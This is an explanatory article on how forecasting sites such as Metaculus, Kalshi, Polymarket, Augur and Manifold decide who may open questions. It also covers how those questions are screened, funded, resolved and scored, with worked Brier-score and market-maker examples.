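# Curated and permissionless question creation in crowd forecasting of technology

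## What do "curated" and "permissionless" mean on a forecasting platform?

Crowd forecasting means asking many people how likely a future event is and combining their answers into one probability. Several public websites let users forecast elections, inflation, wars and the progress of technologies such as artificial intelligence, and keep a record of how the forecasts turned out. Some award prizes, some run on play money, and some let people bet real money.

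The sites also differ in who may open a question. Under curated question creation, a question opens only after staff, a client or appointed moderators have written or approved it. Under permissionless (or open) question creation, any user can open a question without prior approval, though someone may take it down later. In mixed designs, users propose the questions, and a deposit, a template, a vote or a later review limits which ones stay up.

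### One question from idea to score

Suppose a user wants to know how fast AI coding tools will improve, so she drafts the question "Will the public leaderboard of coding test T show a score of 90% or more before 1 July 2027?" What happens next depends on the site. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, any logged-in user can submit a draft, and moderators choose which drafts to publish. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a site run by the American research organisation RAND, the site's own team selects every question to suit its research priorities, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. On Augur, a betting market that runs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), nobody screens the draft. The question opens once its author has paid a transaction fee and put down refundable deposits, according to Augur's *Market Creation Explained*.

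Whoever does the screening, the question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding which outcome counts and on what evidence. The criteria for the coding question would have to name the leaderboard's web page and the deadline's time zone. They should also cover cases such as the test's owners withdrawing a score or closing the leaderboard. Metaculus likens these criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret the wording differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of her own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions. Even careful wording can rest on a false assumption. One Metaculus question asked whether Facebook would add a feature before 2026 to explain its news feed recommendations, but the author did not know that Facebook had already done so before the question opened.

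Forecasters then answer in one of two ways. In a prediction poll, the method Metaculus uses, they state probabilities directly, and the platform combines and scores them. Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, and hides it for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts do not sway later ones.

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out, usually $1, if the event happens. The price serves as the probability, so a "yes" share priced at $0.30 in the coding question implies a chance of about 30%. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects each share to pay $0.50 on average, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* explains that a trader has a reason to buy or sell unless the price matches her own estimate.

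Price matches probability only roughly. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) point out that a share always has two prices, the most a buyer will offer and the least a seller will accept. The price on the screen may be the last sale price or the midpoint between those two. In a thin market, one with so few traders or so little money that a single trade can move the price far, the displayed price may be a poor guide to the probability.

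When the deadline passes, a resolver (a person, a committee or a voting system) declares the outcome. At Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions. Besides Yes and No, they can mark a question Ambiguous when the evidence about what happened is unclear, or annul it when the facts are clear but the wording did not provide for them. Neither kind of question counts towards anyone's score. Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade such shares for dollars, also settles its own questions, using the rules and data source named in each contract. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the usual wait ranges from one hour to more than twelve.

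### Scoring the forecasts

The commonest measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. Write f for the forecast probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened and 30% to one that did not would score as follows:

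(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09  
Brier score = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

Someone who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25. Some platforms add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles the score. Hypermind (2026), a French company's study of its own prediction market, does this because many of its questions have more than two possible answers. Its score of 0.249 on two-outcome questions corresponds to about 0.125 on the ordinary scale. Metaculus reports 0.108 for its crowd on questions that resolved in 2021, so a reader who missed the doubling would think Hypermind's squared errors were more than twice as large as Metaculus's.

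Simpler scores can reward dishonesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* takes the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose she believes the chance is 80%. Reporting 80% earns her 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while reporting 100% earns her 0.8, so she does best by exaggerating. A scoring rule is "proper" if she does best by reporting what she believes. The Brier score passes this test. If she believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected score is

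p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is smallest when q = p.

Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability cannot expect a Brier score below the leftover term, p(1 − p). This term is 0.25 for a coin toss and less than 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. Whoever chooses the questions therefore influences the scores, and a site full of near-certainties can have better Brier scores than a site full of open contests even if its users are less skilled.

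Many platforms try to correct for this by scoring each person relative to the others on the same question, but forecasters can manipulate these scores. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a forecaster who opens many puppet accounts and enters bad forecasts on the questions she has answered herself, which improves her relative score but makes the crowd's forecast worse.

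Calibration is a separate test of whether events given a probability of X% happen X% of the time. On a well-calibrated platform, about two in three shares that trade at 67 cents should pay out. Hypermind checked 1,141 of its markets from May 2014 to July 2026, grouping trades into bands of five percentage points. Prices and actual frequencies differed by just under one percentage point on average.

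A forecast can be well calibrated without being informative. Anyone can be perfectly calibrated on coin tosses by always saying 50%. In the same study, 88% of 347,373 Kalshi markets were priced between 45% and 50% at the midpoint of their lives. These were mostly short, recurring contracts. The events in that band happened 45.8% of the time, close to the average price of 47.5%, so the prices were accurate but gave traders little information.

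### Four separate powers

The coding question depended on four people or groups: whoever proposed it, screened it, funded it and declared the outcome. A platform can open one of these roles to everyone while reserving another for its staff. Rahman and colleagues similarly assess blockchain markets by asking separately whether outsiders can choose the topic, trade, close the market and withdraw their winnings. They count a market as decentralised if at least one of these actions is open to everyone.

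Funding is the least visible of the four. People need a reason to answer a question, and in a poll that reason is often a prize. Outside partners join Metaculus in running many of its tournaments. A market also needs someone to take the other side of the first trade, because any dollar one trader wins, someone else must lose. Either someone puts up money that traders can win, or the first trader waits for another with the opposite view. On Manifold, a play-money site, the question's author puts up the money. An early description on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the fee for a new market as 50 units of play currency, which went into a pool for others to trade against. New users at the time received 500 units free, enough to open ten markets. On Kalshi, the first trader waits to be paired with someone who disagrees, and together they put up the full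 payout.

| Platform | Method and stakes | Proposes | Screens | Funds | Resolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | Poll, no stakes | Staff and clients | Staff | Good Judgment and sponsors | Staff |
| Metaculus | Poll, some cash prizes | Staff and any user | Staff and appointed moderators | Metaculus and partners | Administrators |
| Hypermind | Play-money market, cash prizes | Staff and clients | Staff | Hypermind and clients | Hypermind |
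| Kalshi | Real-money market | Staff; users suggest | Staff, under US regulation | Traders | Kalshi |
| Polymarket | Cryptocurrency market | Staff; users suggest | Staff | Traders | Token holders vote if someone disputes the outcome |
| Augur | Cryptocurrency market | Any user | Nobody beforehand | Question's author and traders | Reporter whom the author names; token holders can dispute |
| Manifold | Play-money market | Any user | Nobody beforehand | Question's author | Question's author |

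Good Judgment Open is the public site of Good Judgment, a company that also sells forecasts by a professional panel. According to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, the site has more than 100,000 members. The "Open" in its name refers to who may forecast, and the questions are curated. Hypermind gives its clients a larger role by letting them put their own questions to its panel of forecasters, with staff helping on the wording, according to its *Usage & Benefits*.

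Polymarket users cannot open a market, though readers often assume they can because the platform runs on a blockchain, uses cryptocurrency for trading, and is often described by journalists as decentralised. According to Polymarket's *Suggesting Markets*, users should post ideas in the company's Discord chat, with draft rules and sources, or tag the company on X. Rahman and colleagues therefore classify its choice of topics as closed, like Kalshi's.

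A platform's staff can also be quick and adventurous in choosing questions, and using a blockchain has little to do with the choice of subject. In October 2024 a trailer announced a documentary about the identity of Bitcoin's anonymous inventor. By the next day Polymarket had opened a market on whom the film would name, and traders went on to exchange $44 million there. The company itself set up the market, though Rahman and colleagues cite it as an example of the niche topics that decentralised markets make possible.

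Polymarket does give up control when someone disputes an outcome. Holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token belonging to a separate system, then vote on the result. By contrast, Manifold, first called Mantic Markets, began by letting anyone create a market and having that person decide the outcome. Augur also lets anyone create a market, but the creator doesn't have the final say. The creator names a reporter, usually herself, who declares a provisional result that any holder of Augur's own token can challenge.

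A single site can assign these powers differently from one question to the next. Metaculus users can create private questions without review, invite up to 19 other people to forecast on them, and resolve them as they see fit. These questions stay off the public site and do not affect the rankings. Metaculus may name a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the outcome, for questions that it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site.

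Screening can also be split between parties. Kalshi's *Suggesting a New Market* tells users to send ideas to the company's markets team, but exchanges like Kalshi must also certify their contracts to a regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026) reports that in July 2026 CFTC staff objected to exchanges that covered many possible contracts with one broad template. Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, plans to make templates the main control. According to CoinMarketCap's *Hyperliquid's HIP-4 Opens Prediction Markets to Permissionless Deployment*, anyone who locks up 500,000 of its tokens could open a market, while the operators of its blockchain would vote on which templates to allow. This design mixes curated and permissionless creation, and a deposit that large would keep most people out.

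### Why a direct comparison misleads

It is hard to judge the two arrangements by comparing the accuracy of open and curated platforms, because the platforms differ in much besides who writes the questions. Manifold uses play money and Kalshi uses dollars. Metaculus runs a poll, while Augur runs a market that only people with cryptocurrency can enter. If Manifold's forecasts proved worse than Kalshi's, openness might be the cause, but so might smaller stakes or a different set of traders.

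The mix of questions can change a ranking by itself. Hypermind compared its own Brier score, 0.119 on the ordinary scale, with scores for a few hundred Polymarket and Kalshi markets that an independent project, Brier.fyi, had collected. Polymarket scored 0.165 and Kalshi 0.199. Hypermind then recalculated both scores as if the two platforms had listed the same mix of subjects as Hypermind, with far less sport. Polymarket's score became 0.155 and Kalshi's 0.151, so Kalshi overtook Polymarket with no change in the forecasts. All three companies curate their questions. Hypermind was assessing its own product, and concluded only that the three were probably about equally accurate.

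Researchers can remove much of this distortion by comparing, over the same dates, matched questions that have equivalent resolution criteria on two or more platforms. Differences in money, users and method remain. The comparison also leaves out the unusual questions that appear only where anyone may ask.

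## How do curated platforms choose their questions?

On a curated platform, someone decides whether each question is worth asking before the crowd sees it. The choice depends on whom that person answers to. A government client wants forecasts that bear on its decisions, while a volunteer moderator mostly wants questions that will resolve without dispute. A commercial exchange needs contracts that people will trade and its regulator will allow.

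### Questions written for a client

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). IARPA paid five university-based teams to recruit volunteer forecasters and combine their answers by any method they liked, but the intelligence community chose all the questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 200 questions in the 2011 to 2013 contest, on subjects such as Brent crude oil prices and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe.

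IARPA released the questions periodically, each with a deadline. *Compromising improves forecasting*, a reanalysis of data from the tournament, gives the example of a 2011 question about whether Joseph Kabila would still be president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo at the end of January 2012. Most events resolved within twelve months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, so IARPA could check the forecasts against what happened.

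All five teams answered the same questions over the same dates, so differences between their scores came from their methods and people. The Good Judgment Project, a research group led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the other teams by 40%. Its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. The company Good Judgment later grew out of this group. The tournament did not compare sources of questions, so it cannot show whether people forecast better on questions from a client than on questions from users.

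Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that IARPA handed question writing to Good Judgment in the third year, and a team of political scientists there took it on. He also said that question writers face a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A rigorous question settles by a fixed date and leaves nothing to argue about, while a relevant one bears on something policymakers care about, such as the stability of the eurozone. Rigorous questions tend to be small, and a policymaker can fairly ask what Spanish bond yields reveal about the euro's survival. Tetlock admitted that critics compare forecasting tournaments to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there.

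Tetlock's remedy was the question cluster, a set of small questions that each bear a little on a larger one. Nobody can score the question "Will China become more aggressive?", but forecasters can give probabilities for a clash with Japan around disputed islands, a rise in defence spending and a dozen other relevant events. The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that such events might have separate causes and together show nothing about the larger question. Tetlock agreed that they proved nothing about it, and claimed only that the answers would shift a debate toward one side or the other.

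Foretell, a pilot site that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University launched in 2020, put a simplified version of this idea into practice. According to *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), staff first wrote three scenarios for 2025, which differed in relations between the United States and China and in the fortunes of the American AI industry. For each scenario, they listed trends that would come before it, such as rising tension between the two countries. They then chose measurable proxies for each trend. For tension, these were trade between the countries, visas for highly skilled Chinese workers, American public opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. Staff made all these choices before the crowd began forecasting the figures.

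Staff next compared each forecast with a projection from past data:

trend departure = gap between crowd forecast and projection / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

The crowd expected $505 billion in trade for 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142/156, or about 0.9. The other three measures of tension were 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and the four averaged 0.6. Page and colleagues note that if trade counted for half the total and the airspace flights for a tenth, the result would be 0.8. The curators' choice of weights could therefore change the result even if the forecasts stayed the same.

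Foretell became INFER in 2022, when a University of Maryland laboratory took it over with the software company Cultivate Labs and money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Users could suggest questions, but the INFER team chose them and made the final decision on outcomes, according to the help page that the RAND Forecasting Initiative inherited from INFER. The team also published the reasons for its choices. When INFER opened a set of questions on synthetic biology in the energy industry in 2022, a post on RAND's *RFI Blog* explained why the team had selected them and what they would help reveal about the field.

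RAND relaunched the site under its own name in September 2024. In May 2025, RAND hoped to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions, but the programme has since ended. RAND keeps a read-only archive, with totals of 3,433 forecasters and 409 published questions.

### SciCast's questions from experts and users

IARPA tried a looser arrangement for science and technology. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, the programme looked for ways to generate questions from scientific papers and patents, and to have more than 10,000 scientists and engineers help write and resolve them. Its public platform was SciCast, a play-money prediction market that George Mason University ran from 2013 to 2015.

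SciCast's staff opened the site with a little over a hundred questions, many of them from leading experts. In *Announcing*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson, one of the site's designers, hoped soon to have thousands, mostly from users. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) gives an example of how users could add them. One of the first questions was whether Amazon would deliver a package by drone before the end of 2017. Someone discussing it mentioned a report by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, and any forecaster could then write a new question about the FAA's coming rules. Neither announcement mentions a review of users' questions before they opened, so SciCast falls somewhere between curated and permissionless.

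The author of the new question could also link it to the old one. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a favourable FAA rule at 50%. They think Amazon has a 70% chance of making the delivery if the rule comes and a 20% chance if it does not. The chance of a delivery is then

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

If news raises the chance of the rule to 80%, SciCast recalculates without anyone touching the Amazon question:

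0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

Foretell's staff decided how much each small question counted towards the large one. On SciCast, forecasters set the strength of the link between questions and could lose points if they set it badly.

SciCast did not receive a large number of questions from users. A year after the site's launch, Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) reported in *SciCast* that it had more than 10,000 users but held only about 800 questions and drew only about 200 forecasts a day, or one per question every four days. Small payments for activity produced sharp spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. The site also took subjects from journalists. IEEE Spectrum's *Question Authority* invited readers of six articles in the engineering magazine's forecast issue for 2015 to bet on matching SciCast questions, on subjects including robots, solar power and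 smart cars. SciCast then lost its main IARPA funding and went on hiatus, according to Wikipedia's article *SciCast*.

### Moderated submission at Metaculus

Metaculus considers users' drafts on almost any subject. Its main interests, according to its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, are science, technology, effective altruism, AI, health, geopolitics and events at least ten years away. Volunteer moderators elected by the site's users read the drafts, ask for revisions and accept the questions that are ready, typically within a week or two.

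Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* sets out what the platform looks for in a question. For the earlier draft about coding test T, the author should supply about 100 words of background, since many readers will never have heard of the test. The deadline must be a calendar date, because "within a year" is unclear to someone who finds the question later. The author must also decide whether the question is about the leaderboard itself or how good the tools are. Metaculus assumes the second unless she stresses otherwise, and it wants the criteria to include a fallback source if the question is about the tools.

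Moderators are wary of any question that depends on someone's choice of words. Metaculus gives the example of asking when the loser of the 2020 American presidential election would concede. A public figure under pressure will often say something vague, and forecasters will then argue over whether it counts. A question on whether a company will announce that it has built "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) can cause the same problem. *Best practices for question writing*, Parallel Forecast's guide to technical forecasting questions, gives "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term.

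Authors should also apply Tetlock's "clairvoyance test" to their drafts. A question passes if someone who can see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. Metaculus warns that "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because nobody has defined an AI's goals well enough to tell one from another. The recommended fix is to ask several narrow questions instead, much as in Tetlock's clusters.

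Metaculus rejects some drafts because of their subject. It does not allow questions about when a named person will die, though an author may ask when a politician will leave office. It also discourages questions that could tempt someone to cause harm. Moderators imagine stakes high enough for a forecaster to interfere with the outcome, and they normally reject the question if that interference would be illegal or harmful. They may make an exception where the public interest is clear, so a question on whether terrorists will use AI to attack a power grid would depend on their judgement. Two moderators or administrators must carefully read any question on a highly controversial subject.

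In early 2025 Metaculus' *Community Guidelines* still provided for the election of volunteers. The outside partners in Metaculus tournaments include nonprofits and government agencies that want forecasts for their own decisions, which brings part of the site close to the client model. For its annual contest with the blog Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus advertised the 2025 questions as chosen by the blog's author, Scott Alexander. Before the 2026 contest, Alexander wrote in *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* that Metaculus now did all the work, and he invited readers to send in ideas, with prizes for the ten best contributors.

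### Listing on a regulated exchange

Kalshi's staff choose its contracts, and American law holds the company responsible for each one. *The Right to Ask a Question*, a blog post by It's Not Gambling on whether Polymarket could let users create markets, explains the procedure. To self-certify a contract, an exchange files it online with its regulator, the CFTC, certifies that the contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act, and waits one business day before opening it. The exchange can instead ask the CFTC to approve the contract, but that takes 45 days or more.

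Most of the checking has to happen inside the exchange before it files, since the review period is only one business day and an exchange that breaks the rules can lose its licence. According to the post, an American exchange would have to approve every user's contract individually, so users could do little more than make suggestions.

The most important of these rules is that an exchange may list only contracts that are not readily open to manipulation. Under the CFTC's guidance, staff should look at where the settlement figure comes from. If the figure is a price based on very few transactions, someone could shift it cheaply and collect on the contract. If a private company calculates the figure, the exchange should check that the company's employees have little opportunity or reason to distort it. *It's Not Gambling* reads the guidance as a bar to contracts with few traders, but the passage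 it quotes is about the market that supplies the figure. A contract with few traders that settles on a reliable figure is a different problem. For coding test T, Kalshi would have to consider who can edit the leaderboard and whether any of them might trade.

The Commodity Exchange Act also lets the CFTC prohibit contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that breaks federal or state law. Several of the worst things people fear from advanced AI, such as a large criminal cyberattack, fall within or close to these categories, so a regulated exchange has a legal reason to avoid questions about them, however useful the forecasts might be.

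### Polymarket's editorial team

Polymarket's users can suggest markets, but a group called the Markets Team decides which ones to create. Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) report in *Prediction Laundering* that the team weighs a proposal's news value, the likely demand from traders and whether anyone could settle it. They describe this choice as the first of four stages in which uncertain, self-interested bets come to look like objective knowledge.

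The four-month study had two parts. The researchers first observed the Polymarket site and discussions of it on X, Reddit and Discord, and tracked large traders' activity on the blockchain. They then met individually with 27 people, who thought aloud while looking at live markets, answered questions, and responded to screenshots and comment threads from the first part. Ten participants had training in fields such as computer science or economics, and ten knew little or nothing about cryptocurrency.

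One of the trained participants, an experienced cryptocurrency user, gave the most detailed account of how questions were selected. This person said that moderators would reject "Will the new iPhone be a success?" as too vague, along with subjects that were too strange or morally objectionable, such as somebody getting hurt. The remaining questions were "measurable, legible, and fit their brand".

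The interviewees were users and outsiders, so their accounts show how curation looks to people who don't do it. Rohanifar and colleagues treat the rejection of vague questions as part of a "sanitisation" of the future, but Metaculus would reject the iPhone question too, and any resolver would struggle with it. The remark about the brand suggests a concern more specific to a company that sells trades, though it rests on one participant's impression.

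### Benefits and costs of curation

The most obvious benefit of review is clear wording. A second reader can spot ambiguous phrases before a question opens, when they are still easy to change. Metaculus strongly discourages edits after a question opens because they change what people have already forecast on. Review still misses some problems, as it did with the Metaculus question about Facebook's news feed.

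A short list of questions also concentrates people's attention. Forecasters in RAND's archive made 200,901 forecasts, about 490 per published question. At SciCast's rate in early 2015, an average question would have collected about 90 forecasts in a year. More than 4,500 people entered the 2025 Metaculus contest, which had 33 questions. Prizes and publicity account for some of these differences, so the figures are a rough guide to the effect of a short list.

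Curators can also tie questions to a decision, as Foretell tried to do. This is the strongest argument for letting clients choose the questions, but choosing relevant questions did not by itself lead intelligence analysts to use the forecasts much. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed people about ACE and about a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran internally. Both often produced more accurate forecasts than traditional analysis, but analysts cited them in only about two finished reports a year, and the internal market has closed.

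The drawback of curation is delay. If a user drafts a question at the start of a month on whether a company will release an AI model by the end of it, a two-week wait takes up about half the time available for forecasting. Metaculus moderators can waive the usual background text for an urgent and valuable question, but someone first has to notice that it is urgent.

Staff time also limits which questions a platform accepts. Metaculus rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it seems important enough to deserve the effort. A question that can be resolved by looking up a number on a public web page easily meets this limit. Establishing whether an AI system played a decisive part in a scientific discovery might take days, so whoever proposes such a question has to persuade the moderators that it is worth the effort. Platforms that rely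 on paid teams are also at risk of closing. SciCast stopped when its main funder withdrew, and RAND has closed its forecasting site too.

Curators can only ask about futures that occur to them. Foretell's two themes, relations with China and the state of the AI industry, gave four possible scenarios. After consulting experts, staff dropped the one in which tensions eased while the industry declined, because they judged it unlikely. That may have been good judgement, but it meant that the crowd's forecasts could never count in that scenario's favour. One of the main reasons to ask a crowd is to find out where it disagrees with the experts.

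Commercial sites also consider profit when choosing questions. In *What Prediction Markets Can See*, Adegbenro (2026) models a company that lists a contract if the expected fees exceed the cost of settling it. Public attention raises the expected fees. Settlement legibility, meaning how easily third parties can word, source and settle an uncertainty as a contract, lowers the cost. In this model, the forecast's value to people who never trade does not affect the decision.

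If companies choose questions for commercial reasons, hard-to-settle contracts should attract the most money, since nothing else would justify the trouble of listing them. Adegbenro predicted this pattern before analyzing the data and found it among 269 contracts about Africa and Latin America on Polymarket and Kalshi. For instance, contracts on possible American military action in Venezuela were among the hardest to settle and the most heavily traded. The pattern is consistent with a commercial motive but doesn't prove one. Wars may be both gripping and hard to define, in which case the same pattern would appear on a site that listed every question.

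## How do open platforms work, and why have some added gates?

Open platforms let users choose the questions, but someone still has to fund the first trades and declare the result. Most of the gates they have added apply to those two jobs or to how easily other users can find a question, and few stop anyone from asking one.

### Idea Futures and company markets

In 1988 Robin Hanson, who later helped design SciCast, had the idea of betting markets on questions in science and technology. Because gambling laws ruled out real money, a discussion group in Calgary built a play-money version for the web, called Idea Futures, which later became the Foresight Exchange. According to *Idea Futures*, an account by Ars Electronica, the arts organisation that gave the site a prize, the developers announced a test version on 23 September 1994, and players could add their own questions by 6 October. The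 site had about 30 users after a month and more than 600 by April 1995.

The Los Angeles Daily News (1995) counted about 150 questions, on subjects including a cure for AIDS, time travel and Fermat's Last Theorem. Players received $50 in play money a week. A share that would pay $1 if nudity appeared on network television by 1999 cost 80 cents.

Hanson wrote that anyone could submit any claim. In practice, according to Midas Oracle's *HISTORY*, members of the site's mailing lists worked on the wording of claims before creating them, and independent judges declared the outcomes. The site therefore controlled how questions were resolved more tightly than how they were created. The Alberta Research Council, which employed two of the developers, saw the site as a tool for following new technology. One of its department heads called it "a cheap way to get the opinions of 600 people".

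The site stayed small, with just over 1,500 players and 200 questions by Hanson's later count. Its administrator, Ken Kittlitz, reported in *Status of Idea Futures Project* (1999) that companies and universities had tried the software but plans to sell it had not worked out. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit interested in future technologies, ran a copy for its members. Its *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) reports that members added two claims that year about how and when AI would appear. In 2005, Kittlitz's wish list in *ideafutures Project Page* still included a program that would trade on every new claim. Without one, a claim's first trader had to wait for somebody who disagreed.

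Some companies have run markets open only to their own staff. Manifold cites Google's internal markets as evidence that play money can produce good forecasts. Augur cites Best Buy, an American electronics retailer, which tried using a market to predict whether a store in Shanghai would open on time. Neither mentions whether ordinary employees could add questions, so these markets are weak examples of open creation.

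### Opening a question on Augur

Augur was designed to work without an operator. According to *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2018), its developers only publish the software and cannot approve a market, cancel a trade or decide an outcome.

Suppose the author of the earlier question about coding test T wants to open it on Augur. She writes the question and sets an event end time, when trading ends and reporting begins. If the answer is still unknown then, the market counts as invalid, so Augur advises leaving a generous margin. For a deadline of 1 July 2027, she might choose 3 July. She can name a website as the source for the answer or rely on general knowledge. A leaderboard that overwrites old scores would be a poor source, because people settling a dispute may need to check those scores months later.

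The creator of an Augur market names a reporter, who has three days after the market's end time to declare a result. The creator also sets a fee, which traders pay when they cash in their shares. The fee is typically about 1%, and Augur's interface hides markets that charge 5% or more unless users change the setting.

Finally, she puts down two deposits. She gets one back unless the market turns out to be invalid. She loses the other if her reporter misses the three-day window, and it goes to the first outsider who reports the correct result. A single transaction creates the market, and trading can begin at once.

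The transaction itself typically cost a few US dollars. If it cost $3 and her fee was 1%, traders would have to cash in $300 worth of shares before she broke even. That might take a long time, because on Augur, as on Kalshi, the first trader needs someone to take the other side of the trade. Augur's original 2015 design had an automatic trading partner, according to Rahman and colleagues, but the developers later dropped it.

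By October 2018 Augur had about 1,200 markets, but someone had taken the other side of a bet in only about a tenth of them, according to BreakerMag's *The Hype, the Horror, and the Letdown of Prediction Market Augur* (2018). One market showed a 65% chance that the foundation behind Augur would face regulatory action by the end of the year, but that number was the author's opening offer and nobody had traded on it. Augur's token, which first sold for 60 cents in 2015 and briefly touched $100 in late 2017, had fallen to about $13. Cryptocurrencies fell widely in 2018, so the token's price is a poor measure of use.

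Augur was also hard to use. New users had to download a program and connect it to the Ethereum network. They then had to buy ether, the network's currency, to bet, and Augur's own token to create a market. Most of the money went into markets on cryptocurrency prices. These markets look much like the binary options that the CFTC was penalising other companies for selling without approval. The press wrote mainly about markets on whether public figures would die by a certain date, although these held little or no money.

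Nobody could delete those markets. Predictions.Global, a separate site that listed Augur's markets, removed them, but as Rahman and colleagues point out, users could still reach them through another interface or by using the software directly. Augur's own interface now offers fixed-wording templates that are likely to produce a valid question, and it labels custom questions as such. These gates affect what visitors see, but the underlying software still accepts any question.

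Augur's second version, which Rahman and colleagues date to 2019, replaced ether with DAI, a token that tracks the dollar, so traders no longer had to bet on the price of ether as well as on the event. Polymarket followed in 2020. It also used a dollar-linked token, but its staff chose the topics. Rahman and colleagues argue that Polymarket succeeded by departing from designs like Augur's. Having staff choose the topics was only one of several departures, so Polymarket's success is weak evidence against open question creation.

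### The cost of sponsoring a question

Hanson's answer to empty markets was a program that always stands ready to trade, using a sponsor's money. It is known as the logarithmic market scoring rule. Suppose a question has n possible outcomes, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the number of shares in each outcome that traders hold. The program keeps a running total

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … )

and charges each trader the amount by which the trade increases C. The sponsor chooses b. A larger b makes the price harder to move.

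Nobody holds any shares at the start, so C begins at b ln n and each outcome has a price of 1/n. When outcome i happens, the sponsor owes qᵢ and has collected C − b ln n, which gives

sponsor's loss = qᵢ − C + b ln n

C is never smaller than qᵢ, so the loss cannot exceed b ln n. With b = 100 and two outcomes, the maximum loss is about 69 units. A site that sponsored 1,000 such questions could lose up to about 69,000 units.

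The sponsor gets close to this limit only when traders push the price of the correct answer close to 100%, so the money mostly pays for information. But a smaller subsidy makes the price easier to move. Moving it from 50% to 60% takes about 22 units with b = 100 but about 2.2 with b = 10, where the sponsor risks only about 7. If a site spreads the same budget over ten times as many questions, traders need a tenth as much money to move the price in each market.

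The b ln n limit also assumes that every outcome starts at the same price. If the sponsor opens a question at 1% and the event happens, she can lose up to 100 × ln 100, or about 461 units. If 1% was the right probability, her average loss is less than 6 units, but a sponsor of many questions about rare disasters needs reserves to cover any that happen.

Manifold uses a different program, which its developers adapted from the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, according to Manifold's *Market details*. The question author's fee goes into a pool of Yes and No shares. With a fee of 100 and an opening price of 50%, the pool holds 100 of each. A trader who spends 50 units on Yes adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool, then takes out enough Yes shares to bring the product of the two share counts back to 100 × 100 = 10,000. She gets about 83 Yes shares. The pool keeps 150 No shares and about 67 Yes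 shares, so the new price is 150 / (150 + 67), or about 69%.

If the answer is Yes, the Yes shares still in the pool pay out to whoever funded it. Fewer remain when traders have been confident and right, so, according to Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?*, a more accurate market returns less of the fee. The table compares the two programs for a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, ignoring trading fees and later subsidies.

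| Final price of the correct answer | Sponsor's loss, Hanson's rule with b = 100 | Author's loss, Manifold pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 41 | 42 |
| 90% | 59 | 67 |
| 99% | 68 | 90 |

The two are about equally hard to move near 50%. Manifold's pool costs its author more as the price approaches certainty, but never more than the fee, whatever opening price she chooses.

### Manifold's open door

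Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. Manifold let authors decide the outcomes of their own questions, which it called "a crazy new twist on prediction markets". In their launch post on the EA Forum, the founders admitted that an author might be dishonest. According to an early FAQ, "Nothing" would happen if an author resolved a market incorrectly. Users who distrusted an author were supposed to avoid that author's markets.

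Opening a question is much simpler than on Augur. According to *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), the creator only has to write the question and choose an opening probability and a closing date, and may trade in the market like anyone else. In the study's three samples, 90% to 95% of markets opened at the default probability of 50%.

Manifold's fee for creating a market has changed over time. *Market details*, an early set of the site's rules, set it at 100 units of play money, or mana, while the EA Forum description gave it as 50. Under those early rules, market creators also earned a commission on every bet. By 2026, the fee depended on the type of market, and new users received 1,000 mana free. The site also rewarded anyone who created a market during the week with 100 mana.

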